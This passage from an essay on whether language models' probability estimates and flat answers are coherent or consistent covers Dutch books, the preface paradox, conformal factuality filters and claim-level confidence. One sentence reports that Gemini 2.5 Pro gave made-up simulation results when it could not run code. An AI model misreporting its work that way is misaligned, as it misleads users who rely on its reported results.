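Large gaps also predicted inaccurate answers. When the gap was above 0.5, the models' direct answers were two to five times further from the truth than when it was at most 0.1. Part of this link is unavoidable, because if two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be wrong. The gap can still serve as a warning, because a user can check for it without knowing the correct answer.

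The gap between the direct and indirect estimates does not show which to trust. The indirect estimate was closer to the truth on only 39 to 49 percent of Potash's questions, depending on the model. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for estimates about human populations. Frontier models again violated the law of total probability, but their combined estimates for small subgroups often matched human data better than their direct estimates for the whole population. Models may have information about particular groups that they don't fully use when asked for an overall figure.

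Some failures also persist when the instructions change. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability that a plan would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. Averaged over 60 scenarios, the two percentages summed to more than 100 for 14 models, including 110 for GPT-5.4. They summed to less than 100 for Claude Opus 4.6 (95) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (92). Changing the instructions or temperature did not reverse the direction of the deviation in the few models checked. The incoherence disappeared when a scenario stated the probability, so it seems to arise when a model has to form its own estimate.

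Cho and Koshiyama interpret a sum above 100 as optimism, but swapping the labels "success" and "failure" would not change the sum. Such a sum shows that a model gives the two outcomes too much probability in total, but not which of them it overestimates.

They also compared models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. This training lowered the sum in all five pairs of Qwen models and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models. It can make a model's probabilities more coherent, as in one Qwen model where the average sum fell from 116 to almost exactly 100, or less coherent, as in the largest Llama model, where the sum rose from 97 to 112.

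### Whether stronger models are more coherent

In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that language models violated the probability axioms in ways that resembled human errors. That result is now mainly of historical interest. Li and colleagues cite a later comparison in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to almost exactly 1.

The strongest current models tend to do better on difficult questions. Potash found an average gap of 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.37 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus, the average gap was less than two percentage points. But the trend is not reliable. The most coherent model in Andrews and Sarkar's study was GPT-OSS-120B, although they also tested newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In Cho and Koshiyama's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6's sums were further from 100 than those of the smaller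 Haiku 4.5.

A model that does well on one coherence test may not do well on another. It can learn that the probabilities of success and failure must sum to 100 percent and still be unable to keep a dozen related forecasts coherent. For example, GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar added questions linking two stocks or several days.

### Goldstein's argument that models are bound to lose

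According to Goldstein, greater ability won't solve the problem, because any system that answers by predicting the next word will accept bets that guarantee a loss. He supposes that a model is unsure which of several probability estimates is right. In terms of an election that at most one of Diaz and Evans can win, his example is:

| | Weight | Diaz wins | Evans wins | One of them wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
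| First estimate | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second estimate | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third estimate | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Model's most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each estimate is coherent. When someone asks about Diaz or Evans alone, the most probable answer comes from the first estimate. But when someone asks whether one of them will win, the other two estimates are both 30 percent and together outweigh the first, so the most probable answer is 30 percent. If tickets pay $100, the model will buy one on Diaz for $30 and one on Evans for $40, and sell one on "Diaz or Evans" for $30, which leaves it down $40. If either candidate wins, the model collects $100 on one ticket and pays $100 on another. If neither wins, no ticket pays out, so the model loses $40 in every case.

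A person with the same uncertainty would state the weighted averages, which are coherent because 21 and 25 percent sum to 46 percent. The model gives incoherent answers because it picks the most probable answer to each question instead of averaging. Picking answers at random in proportion to their probability would not help, because the model might then use different estimates for different questions.

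The argument has three main premises. First, the model chooses its answers using only its token probabilities. Second, those probabilities are "semantically coherent", meaning they reflect a single view of how likely the propositions are, regardless of how the question is worded. Third, the model is uncertain enough about which estimate is right. If one estimate had a weight above 0.5, its answer to every question would be the most probable one, and the answers would be coherent.

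Goldstein defends the third premise by pointing out that training text contains many different claims about likelihood, and that training discourages extreme predictions. But GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five rounds 95 percent of the time, so it usually had one strongly preferred answer. If the second premise also held, those preferred answers should have been coherent. They often weren't, so the model's answers to related questions probably did not reflect a single view. The model was open to a Dutch book, but mostly not for the reason Goldstein gives.

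Goldstein also considers a model that forms a weighted average at an earlier stage and is then nearly certain of its answer. He thinks this is possible in principle but goes against how next-word prediction works. A model that reasons before it answers can calculate the average in writing. It can list the three estimates for Diaz, multiply each by its weight and add the results. After "0.12 + 0.03 + 0.06 =", the next number is almost certain to be 0.21, so the model can accurately predict it with near certainty despite the variety in the training data.

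*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) provides evidence that models can do Bayesian calculations. The researchers gave models the starting probabilities of eight invented protein classes, the results of successive experiments and the information needed to update the probabilities. Without reasoning, the models typically gave the correct class a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian procedure did. With reasoning, newer models were almost exactly right on the simpler problems. On problems that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported made-up simulation results when it could not run code, but came close to the correct probabilities when it could.

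A model's answers from separate conversations may conflict even if it reasons before answering, because each conversation may start from a different estimate. All seven models in Potash's study reasoned first, and their answers still conflicted to some extent. When different wordings of the same question changed how long a model reasoned, its answers after longer reasoning were no more coherent.

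Goldstein accepts that his argument does not apply within a single conversation, where a model can see its earlier answers and fit the next one to them. Filbry and colleagues tested this with 30 sets of forecasting questions. With each question in a separate conversation, more than half the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and type of error. With the questions in one conversation, the share fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4.

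A model that places real bets could also protect itself by keeping a record of earlier bets, or by charging a margin as bookmakers do. If it buys tickets at prices slightly below its stated probability and sells them at prices slightly above, small incoherences no longer produce a sure loss. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, a margin of 1 cent per dollar of stake would have removed the average guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B in 94 of the 100 cases, but would have made little difference against Mistral Small 3.2.

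## Which inconsistencies in model answers resemble the preface

Most people who use a language model see answers such as "yes" or "1887" without probabilities. When some of those answers conflict, the model may be in the position of Makinson's author, or it may have made a mistake. Which of these it is depends on which answers express outright beliefs and what kind of conflict they are in.

### When an answer expresses outright belief

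People often give answers they don't believe. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked 106 people to pick the winners of nine Oscar categories with five nominees each. On average, they expected 4.29 of their nine picks to be right, which is less than an even chance per pick. Someone with credence 0.4 in one nominee and 0.15 in each of the others should pick the first, but she hardly believes that it will win. Likewise, when a model has to choose from a list, its answer may reflect a credence far below any plausible threshold for belief.

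The missing element here is what philosophers of language call assertion, which means presenting oneself as believing something or having grounds for it. This is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd even though both halves could be true, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. The absurdity disappears if a pupil reads "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet and then adds that she doesn't believe it, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit her to it. Picking an option on a multiple-choice test is somewhere between reading aloud and asserting.

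Models seem to recognise this difference in other speakers. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether such sentences made sense. When the models reasoned first, the share of "yes" answers was 53 percentage points higher if the speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet than if she was asserting it. Without reasoning, the difference was 40 points. For an ordinary sentence, the worksheet raised the share by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. But the models were worse at working out what state of mind a speaker must be in, and their written reasoning suggests that they were applying a rule they had learned about the paradox. The study therefore gives little reason to think that a model's own answers always express what it believes.

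A better guide is what happens to an answer when the model no longer has to choose:

- A guess is an answer the model gives only because the prompt demands one. If "I'm not sure" is an option, the model takes it.
- A hedged answer, such as "probably 1887", commits the model only to a probability. It is consistent with the true date being 1889.
- A firm answer comes without qualification even though the model could have declined. The model gives the same answer when someone rewords the question, and reports high confidence in it.

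Only firm answers are good evidence of outright belief, and a stable answer can still be a guess. A model that always picks the most likely option will repeat a 40 percent guess every time. High stated confidence can mislead too, but if the title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) is accurate, it is a better sign of what a model is committed to than of whether the model is right.

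A firm answer can be false. *DECK* (2026) sorts wrong answers by how consistently and how confidently a model gives them. It calls a repeated popular misconception "entrenched" and distinguishes it from "confabulation", such as invented details about obscure dates. One long answer can contain both kinds of error. The paper proposes sorting the claims in such an answer by how many of the model's repeated attempts contain each claim and by the probability of the words that express it. It does not test this, partly because claims are hard to match across texts that word and order them differently.

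### Four tests for a conflict like the author's

Suppose that some of a model's firm answers cannot all be true. The conflict resembles the preface if it passes four tests, given here for a belief threshold of t:

- Size: the smallest group of answers that conflict has at least 1/(1 − t) members, as the size bound requires. For a threshold of 0.95, that is 20.
- High credence: the model's credence in every answer in the group is at least t.
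- Coherence: those credences obey the probability axioms.
- No obvious claim to drop: no answer in the group has much weaker support than the rest.

The size test follows from the credence and coherence tests, but a reader can apply it to the text alone.

Even a long text can contain an inconsistency that doesn't resemble the preface. If a 60-claim report dates a treaty to 1648 in one paragraph and 1658 in another, those two claims conflict regardless of the other 58.

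The last test comes from Makinson's condition that an inconsistency is tolerable only if removing it would have significant drawbacks. If a model has sources for 59 claims and made up the sixtieth, it can remove that claim while losing almost nothing. A general warning about errors would be a poor substitute for removing it.

Applied to five common kinds of conflict, with a threshold of 0.95, the tests give these results:

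| Case | Size of the conflict | High credences that are also coherent? | No obvious claim to drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to both p and not-p | 2, too small | Impossible | Depends on the evidence |
| An answer that flips when the question is reworded | 2, too small | Impossible | Depends on the wordings |
| Three answers that cannot all be true | 3, too small | Impossible | Depends on the evidence |
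| A 60-claim report and a warning that it contains an error | 61, large enough | Possible | Only if no claim is clearly weaker |
| "No" for each of 1,000 equally likely suspects, one of whom is guilty | 1,001, large enough | Yes | Yes |

A model that answers "yes" to both p and not-p is either guessing about one of them or has credences that sum to more than 1. Neither is justified in the way that an author is justified in believing each claim in a long book while also believing that the book contains an error.

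A flip is harder to interpret, and a single one shows very little. If a model has credence 0.95 in an answer and samples its replies in that proportion, two identical requests will get different replies almost one time in ten. But if the model reliably answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to another, it is treating one proposition as two. It might have misread one of the questions, or it might have no settled view and be following cues in the wording. Either way, it does not have 20 well-supported beliefs that happen to conflict.

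Suppose a model places town A north of town B, B north of C, and C north of A. By the size bound, the model should have hedged at least one of these three claims. Some models fail to detect such a conflict even when the claims are given to them, so they can't be tolerating it for a good reason. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models 380 contradictory sets of spatial relations and allowed them to reply that the relations were inconsistent. GPT-4o did so in 15 percent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58 percent, and o4-mini, a model that reasons before answering, in 99 percent.

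### The long report and the thousand suspects

A model's 60-claim report resembles the preface only if the model says outright that the report contains an error. If it warns only that the report *probably* contains one, the report is consistent. If the model has credence 0.95 in each claim and errors are independent, its credence that the report contains an error should be about 0.954, so all 61 statements reach the threshold for belief.

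The model would have good reason for the warning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues on statistical grounds that even well-trained base models, which have learned only to predict text, should be expected to make certain kinds of errors. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would fail to model the text it learned from. However, a developer could also train a model to end every long answer with the same disclaimer. That disclaimer would not reflect the model's credence that the answer contains an error, whether the answer made three claims or 60.

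Real reports may also fail the fourth test, since a model is usually more confident in some claims than in others. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) checked 100 claims from model-written biographies and found 83 supported, five contradicted and 12 that the evidence didn't settle. Average stated confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the contradicted ones. Subtracting each confidence from 1 and adding the results for these 88 claims gives about 7.6 expected errors. The evidence contradicted five, so a general warning would have been justified.

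But the confidences also gave some idea of where the errors were. In about 88 percent of comparisons between a supported claim and a contradicted one, the supported claim had the higher confidence. A model with this information should recheck or qualify its least certain claims first. Any inconsistency left after that would be closer to Makinson's case, because this rechecking can miss errors the model is confident about. One of the five false claims had a confidence of at least 0.90. These figures are rough because the sample contained only five false claims.

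The case of the suspects passes all four tests, even though it is a lottery. If exactly one of 1,000 people leaked a document and the evidence against each is the same, the model's credence that any given person is innocent is 0.999. But the model has no separate evidence about any of them, so Nelkin and Smith would object to each "no" answer, though they could accept the claims in a well-sourced report. The tests identify inconsistencies that coherent credences allow, but they can't distinguish a belief based on evidence about a person from one based on odds.

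*Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) describes how someone who accepts whatever is probable enough might answer such questions. If the lottery is just large enough for one ticket's loss to meet her threshold, she answers with a categorical "no" when asked about a single ticket. When asked whether two tickets will both lose, she says she doesn't know and gives a probability. A model could treat the suspects similarly, clearing any one of them outright but not a long list. An investigator who asked about each person separately and crossed off every name would still end up with no suspects. The answer "Almost certainly not, but no less likely than anyone else" would avoid this, and it is consistent with any one of the 1,000 being guilty.

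### How often models contradict themselves

For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and four reworded versions of each. One version negated the question, which changed the right answer from "yes" to "no". Others used a double negation or the passive voice, or replaced "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". The models could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined".

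| Model (April 2026) | Original question right | All five versions right | Score on the negated version | Score on the double negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 94.6% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 98.6% | 93.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.9% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 98.6% | 96.0% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 99.1% | 98.0% |

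GPT-5.4-mini got nearly all the original questions right but made at least one mistake on about 40 percent of the sets. A model can answer "yes" to both a question and its plain negation only if it gets at least one of them wrong. The error rates on those two versions therefore show that this happened in at most about 6.5 percent of sets for GPT-5.4-mini and 2.5 percent for GPT-5.4. Most mistakes were on more complicated wordings. GPT-5.4 answered all five versions correctly in only half of the sets built on nested negations, such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?"

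Two answers that contradict each other fail the size test. They also can't both have high, coherent credences, because equivalent questions must get the same credence. The most likely explanation for many of these contradictions is that the model lost track of the negations. In ordinary English, "no" is also an ambiguous reply to a negative question, so some of these answers may not express a belief that cats aren't mammals.

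Other failures were not contradictions. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning setting improved its score from 50 to 94 percent on nested negations but lowered it from 92 to 20 percent on questions about "all" and "some". It then wrongly replied "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions in that category, and every failed set in the category contained at least one such reply. Someone who believes p and suspends judgement on an equivalent claim has consistent beliefs. But if her credences are coherent, they are equal for the two claims, so she violates the Lockean thesis, which applies a single threshold to both. Excluding the "all" and "some" questions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning got all five versions right 97.7 percent of the time.

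Gu and Chen's questions have answers that follow from logic or from facts everyone knows, so they leave little room for reasonable doubt. Where models are less sure, they can support several rival answers at once. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured six models' confidence in each of a question's four options. Averaged across the models, these confidences totaled roughly 198 to 315 percent when each option appeared as the model's own answer, and 135 to 243 percent when a user had supplied the options. Coherent credences in rival answers can't total more than 100 percent, so these fail the coherence test by a wide margin.

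A test for contradictions within a single answer needs a stricter definition. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts a contradiction only if two specific passages make incompatible claims about the same thing under the same conditions, and the answer neither withdraws one nor presents them as alternatives. An answer that first identifies an artefact as one type of bronze vessel and later as another would count. The long report with its warning would not, because no two of its 61 statements are incompatible. This definition seems right for measuring mistakes, but a low rate of contradictions under it is no evidence of how often models are in the preface author's position.

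### Answers that change during a conversation

Models also change their answers as a conversation goes on. According to *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted a great deal after debate and persuasion attempts, while Claude 4 Sonnet was more vulnerable to gradual shifts as it read and did research. The models' behaviour in later tasks often didn't match their stated beliefs, because some changed their stated view without fully acting on it and others changed their behaviour without revising what they said.

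If a model says "yes" at the start of a conversation and "no" at the end, it has usually replaced one belief with another, so there is no inconsistent set to test. The change may be reasonable if the conversation contained a good argument, but it is a fault if the user added no evidence, as in Tran's experiment, where asking again was enough to lower the model's confidence. If the model keeps acting on the old view while stating the new one, it may hold both, but that conflict fails the size test because it involves only two claims. Alternatively, only the behaviour or only the statement may express a belief.

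A model that doesn't know an answer may change it for that reason alone, which makes these shifts harder to measure. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which any option would be correct. They then checked whether the model's belief stayed consistent as the text grew longer. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but the same models made more logical errors. Keeping to a view and reasoning correctly from it may therefore be partly separate skills.

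### Removing claims until the whole answer is probably right

An author who wanted to be consistent could cut her book until she no longer expected an error. Conformal factuality methods do this automatically for model answers, cutting each answer to meet a target probability, say 90 percent, that everything left is correct.

The procedure starts with a set of answers that people or another model has already checked. A program splits each answer into claims and scores each claim for how reliable it seems. For each answer, it finds the lowest cutoff that would remove all the false claims. An answer with no errors needs no cutoff, while one with a plausible-looking error needs a high one. With 99 checked answers and a target of 90 percent, the program takes the 90th lowest of these cutoffs. It then deletes every claim in new answers that scores below that cutoff.

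If the new questions are of the same kind as the old ones, the chance that a filtered answer contains no false claims is at least 90 percent. This holds even if the scores are bad or the errors aren't independent, though the program has to delete more claims when the scores are bad.

The target applies to the conjunction of the remaining claims, so a reader can draw conclusions from all of them together. It also removes the grounds for the author's warning, since the probability of an error is at most 10 percent. But the filter would remove most of the claims in the 60-claim report. If each claim has an independent probability of 0.95, two of them are jointly true with probability 0.9025 and three with probability 0.857, so a filter with a target of 90 percent could keep only two of the 60. Even if each claim had a probability of 0.99, it could keep only ten.

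Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured the loss for two older and fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. The models looked up documents in several steps before answering questions from three collections. Another run of the same model judged whether the evidence supported each claim. The ranges cover all six combinations of model and collection:

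| | Answers with no unsupported claims | Claims kept | Answers with anything left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 56–76% | 100% | 100% |
| Target of 90% | 89–91% | 20–60% | 32–78% |
| Target of 95% | 96–97% | 4–31% | 10–51% |

An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no errors. GPT-4o-mini's answers to one collection met the 95 percent target overall, but fewer than 10 percent of them had any content, and only 72 percent of those were fully supported. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for someone who receives a non-empty answer.

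Part of the loss at 95 percent comes from the small number of checked answers. Rehman and Yeh used 30 at a time, which is so few that the cutoff has to be the highest that any of the 30 required. A single answer with a convincing error could then remove most of the claims from all the others. The scores were also crude, because they measured only how similar the claim was to the documents and how similar the documents were to the question.

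Losses can be much smaller. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) reached 90 percent factuality on mathematics problems while keeping at least 80 percent of the claims. They also set a harder standard, under which each step must follow from the problem, known facts and earlier steps. An ordinary filter might delete the second step of a solution and keep the third, which depends on it, but their program keeps a step only together with the steps it relies on. One likely reason for the smaller loss is that a wrong step in a proof spoils whatever follows from it, so mistakes cluster and a given number of them spoils fewer answers.

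A single cutoff also affects different subjects unequally. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) used one cutoff for questions about both inventions and landmarks. It met the target on average but was stricter than necessary for inventions and too lax for landmarks. Adjusting the cutoff to each question brought both subjects closer to the target. Even so, the 90 percent guarantee is an average over many questions, not the probability that a particular answer is free of errors.

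### Stating a confidence for each claim

A model can instead keep the claims and state its confidence in each. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to list the claims it might make and give each a confidence score, such as 0.3 for a date it couldn't verify. A user or developer can then set the confidence below which the system omits a claim.

In the last stage of training, the model earned 1 point for each true claim and lost 0.6 points for every claim, true or false, so a true claim gained 0.4 points overall and a false one lost 0.6. By the calculation Easwaran uses for beliefs, a claim was worth making exactly when its probability of being true was above 0.6. Liu and Wang do not mention the Lockean thesis, but they rewarded the model for following it. The reward also required relevant, checkable claims that matched the model's reasoning, but it had no separate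 penalty for claims that could not all be true. With a threshold that low, a model that maximised this reward could make three such claims, as in the race between three equally good horses.

The share of true claims rose from 46 to 66 percent for biographies and from 75 to 90 percent on another set of long-answer questions. The confidences improved less. On one benchmark, a true claim received a higher confidence than a false one 67 percent of the time, up from 54 percent before training. For biographies the figure was 68 percent, slightly lower than before. A reader of such a report knows that some claims are less certain than others but can't rely on the confidences to find the false ones.

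The confidences in a report's separate claims also don't determine how likely the whole report is to be right. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) multiplies them, which is correct if errors are independent. If we know nothing about how errors are related, the confidences give only a range. For ten claims at 0.95, the product is about 0.60, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. For 60 such claims, the product is about 0.05 and the range is 0 to 0.95. In tests on one set of tasks for AI agents, the product predicted success better than the other rules the paper compared, so treating errors as independent may be a reasonable approximation there.

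A conformal filter leaves a reader with fewer claims, but she can use them together. Claim-level confidence lets her keep many more, though she should combine them only with care. The filter is more useful to someone who needs ten claims to hold at once, for example to plan a medical treatment. It can badly fail someone looking up a single date if it has deleted that date to make the report reliable as a whole.

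### An experiment on single claims and the whole set

No one seems to have published an experiment that measures a model's confidence in each claim of a long answer and, separately, in the answer as a whole, then checks whether the replies are consistent with each other. Cash and colleagues came close. They gave four chatbots 22 trivia questions with two possible answers each, and asked for a confidence rating after every answer and, at the end, an estimate of how many were correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated that about 15 of its answers were right, and about 16 were. GPT-4o estimated 17 and got 14.

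Both models gave 22 answers and then implied that several were wrong, as a preface writer does. But the questions forced a choice, and the models' estimated totals suggest an average credence of only 0.68 for Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. Most of the answers were therefore probably guesses that fail the test for high credence, whether the threshold is 0.95 or 0.8. Cash and colleagues compared the totals with the number of correct answers to measure accuracy. A test of coherence would compare each total with the sum of the model's confidence in each answer.

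*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares parts with a whole on a small scale, checking whether a model's confidence on a question that depends on several facts fits its confidence on the questions about those facts. The paper argues that asking the questions in separate conversations doesn't excuse a mismatch, just as a person's view on whether it will rain should fit her view on whether it will rain and be cold. With only two or three claims, though, the probability that all of them are true stays fairly high, so the preface author's problem doesn't arise.

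A fuller test could start with a 60-claim report that a model has written without having to guess. For each claim, the researcher would start a new conversation and ask, in several wordings, how confident the model is in it. Separate conversations matter because a model that sees all the options together can make its numbers consistent by simple arithmetic, as *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out. In another conversation, the researcher would show the model the whole report and ask how many claims are false and how likely it is that at least one is.

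The expected number of false claims should equal the sum of the probabilities that each claim is false, so a model with confidence 0.95 in each of the 60 claims should estimate three errors. Its probability for at least one error is less constrained, but must lie between the largest of those probabilities and their sum.

The researcher could repeat this with shorter reports to see whether the warning changes with the number of claims. If errors are independent and the model has 0.95 confidence in each claim, the probability of at least one error should be about 0.23 for five claims, 0.64 for 20 and 0.95 for 60. A model that gives the same warning at every length is repeating a stock disclaimer. The researcher could also insert one unsupported claim to see whether the model singles it out or gives only the general warning.

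Finally, after the model has said that the report contains an error, the researcher would ask whether it stands by each claim and whether the whole report is true. A model in the position of Makinson's author would stand by nearly all of its claims and still deny that the whole report is true. If it withdrew its statement about the error, or began to doubt claims it had good evidence for, it would be treating its answers as if they had to be consistent.

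## Whether credal coherence is the only standard models should meet

If a model withdraws a well-supported claim because it has admitted to an error somewhere in its report, it becomes consistent but loses a claim that is probably true. Whether developers should train models to do this depends partly on whether a model's outright beliefs must be consistent or coherent credences are enough.

### From aiming at truth to being consistent

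Hofweber and colleagues argue that both norms apply to models trained for truthfulness. They start by distinguishing belief from other ways of representing the world. Someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant can imagine that she is without making a mistake. She would be making one if she believed it, because a belief ought to be true.

On their view, a model trained only to predict text has no states of this kind, even if it builds a picture of the world to help it predict. A false but simpler picture might work just as well. Developers can make truth part of the purpose of training by rewarding true answers, by selecting training texts for their truth, or by connecting the model to a camera. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding true answers is an imperfect method, since human raters reward what they believe to be true.

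Some conclude that a model that aims at truth ought to be consistent, because inconsistent beliefs conflict with that aim. For credences, they rely on Joyce's proof.

The step to consistency is the weaker one, because the preface author also aims at truth and already admits that at least one of her beliefs is false. To show that she must change something, Hofweber and colleagues would need a further premise, such as that nobody should hold beliefs they know cannot all be true. But following this rule may do little for truth. If the assistant with 500 answers drops its remark that some are wrong, the chance that all its beliefs are true rises from zero to about 0.7 percent, but it gives up a belief in which its credence is 0.993.

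The argument works better for small sets. If n beliefs cannot all be true, at least one in n is false. For the assistant's 501 claims, this guarantees an error rate of at least 0.2 percent, which is less than the 1 percent it already expects in its answers. For three inconsistent beliefs the guaranteed minimum is 33 percent, and for a contradictory pair it is 50 percent. Someone who thinks she is right about 95 percent of the time therefore has a reason to revise a contradictory pair of beliefs, and that reason does not apply to the claims in a long book.

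Even when a model contradicts itself, it can be hard to say what has gone wrong. Unlike the world people learn from, the text models learn from is full of contradictions. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, shows how a model could become incoherent by learning its training text perfectly. Suppose half the texts about some claim assert it and half deny it. Its supporters write 75 percent of the formal texts, and its opponents write 75 percent of the informal ones. The model will then give the claim a probability of 0.75 when a question is formal and 0.25 when it is informal, and training on more text of the same kind would not change this. A bookmaker could sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 75 cents, buy it back for 25 cents by changing the wording, and keep 50 cents whether or not the claim is true.

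A contradiction in a model later trained for truthfulness might therefore be a failure of rationality or a success at its original task. Hofweber and colleagues think researchers could tell which only by controlling how consistent the training text is. In related work, they trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text, and its probabilities seemed to track how incoherent that text was.

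### What the assistant would lose by becoming consistent

The assistant with 500 answers already has coherent credences, and a developer can check this without knowing any of the correct answers. In the stock-forecasting study by Andrews and Sarkar, coherence also clearly distinguished 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while accuracy did so for only 32.

If the assistant also had to be consistent, it would only need to withdraw one answer. But the other 499 and the remark would then imply that the withdrawn answer is wrong, and the assistant's credence in that is only 0.01. If it withdrew more, the remaining answers and the remark would imply only that at least one of the withdrawn answers is wrong. Its credence in this would not reach 0.95 until it had withdrawn 299 answers, about 296 of them correct. To be 95 percent sure that all its remaining answers were right, it could keep only five.

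Alternatively, the assistant could claim that the batch has no errors. Suppose the answers are part numbers a garage is about to order. An owner who expects about five wrong parts can set aside money for returns and check the most expensive orders first. If the assistant tells her there are no errors, she has no reason to do either. The assistant would also be asserting something it is more than 99 percent sure is false. It could avoid this by refusing to discuss its accuracy, but the owner still wouldn't know how many errors to expect.

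The assistant could also deny that it believes anything. An agent with no beliefs has no inconsistent beliefs, but the owner would still have 501 statements that could not all be true. Adding the same denial to every answer would hide the difference between a part number the assistant had checked and one it had guessed. It is also unclear whether the denial would be honest, since philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs. The assistant could honestly say that the question is unsettled and report how confident it is in each answer.

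The assistant could give up less and still become consistent by saying only that there are *almost certainly* some errors. This loses very little when the evidence is a past error rate. But if a reliable supplier reported that exactly one of the 500 part numbers did not exist, "almost certainly" would understate what the assistant had learned, as it would for the reader of Littlejohn's 100 letters.

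### Rules for flat answers

These drawbacks are a good reason not to require complete consistency, but coherent credences do not settle what a model should assert without qualification. Suppose a model has credence 0.5 that a museum is open on Mondays and 0.5 that it is closed. These credences are coherent, but the model might still tell one visitor that the museum is open and another that it is closed, and one of them will plan badly as a result. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that users may implicitly trust a model's forecasts to come from a coherent picture of the world. People who see only a single unqualified answer have even less to warn them that the model's answers conflict.

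A model that gives flat answers therefore needs a rule connecting them to its credences, such as giving one only when its credence is at least 0.9. If its credences are coherent and it follows this rule, any group of its flat answers that cannot all be true must have at least ten members. The model would never say "yes" to both museum questions, but it could still give 500 answers and add that some are wrong. Consistency in small groups would follow from coherence and the rule, so it would not need to be a separate requirement.

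Checking a model's answers for contradictions would still be a useful test. Developers often can't tell what a model's credences are, since different ways of measuring them give different results, but they can see when two of its answers contradict each other. A contradiction shows that either the model's credences are incoherent or it answered without hedging when it wasn't sure enough, but it doesn't show which.

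### How much consistency an interpreter needs

Philosophers in the tradition of Donald Davidson and David Lewis give another reason to expect consistency. They ask how an interpreter could work out what someone believes from what she says and does. An interpreter who doesn't know the speaker's language might start by assuming that she is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. On Davidson's view, as Herrmann and Levinstein describe it, her beliefs must also be largely coherent, because states that did not fit together at all would not be beliefs.

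The preface author easily meets this condition, because her readers can tell what she thinks about each claim and about the book as a whole. It is much harder to tell what someone believes if she answers "yes" to both museum questions. Lewis's version of the principle especially favours the assistant. He thought interpreters should attribute to a person the errors they would have made themselves if they had her evidence and training. Most people with the assistant's record, and no way to find the wrong answers, would probably hold the same 501 beliefs.

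Smolin and Wilder quote a recent criterion from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Whether the assistant meets this criterion depends on what "rational" means. If rational agents must be consistent, none could have all 501 beliefs. If coherent credences are enough, the hypothesis predicts the assistant's actions well. For example, it predicts that the assistant will repeat each answer when asked but deny that the whole batch is right. The criterion therefore can't settle whether rationality requires consistency.

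Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that interpreters can find a model's beliefs from its behaviour alone, so they look for an internal representation of truth. They propose four criteria for calling such a representation belief-like, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about settled questions that the model should be able to answer.
- Coherence: it is consistent or obeys the probability axioms, covers combinations such as "p and q", and does not change when someone rewords a sentence.
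- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its answers. If researchers push "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, for example, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella for the rain.

For outright beliefs, they ask for logical consistency "or near enough". One way to measure how near a model is to consistency is to count the beliefs it would have to drop to become consistent. The assistant would have to drop only one of its 501 beliefs, but so would a model with 501 beliefs that included a single contradictory pair. A better measure is the size of the smallest inconsistent group of beliefs, which is 501 for the assistant and two for the other model.

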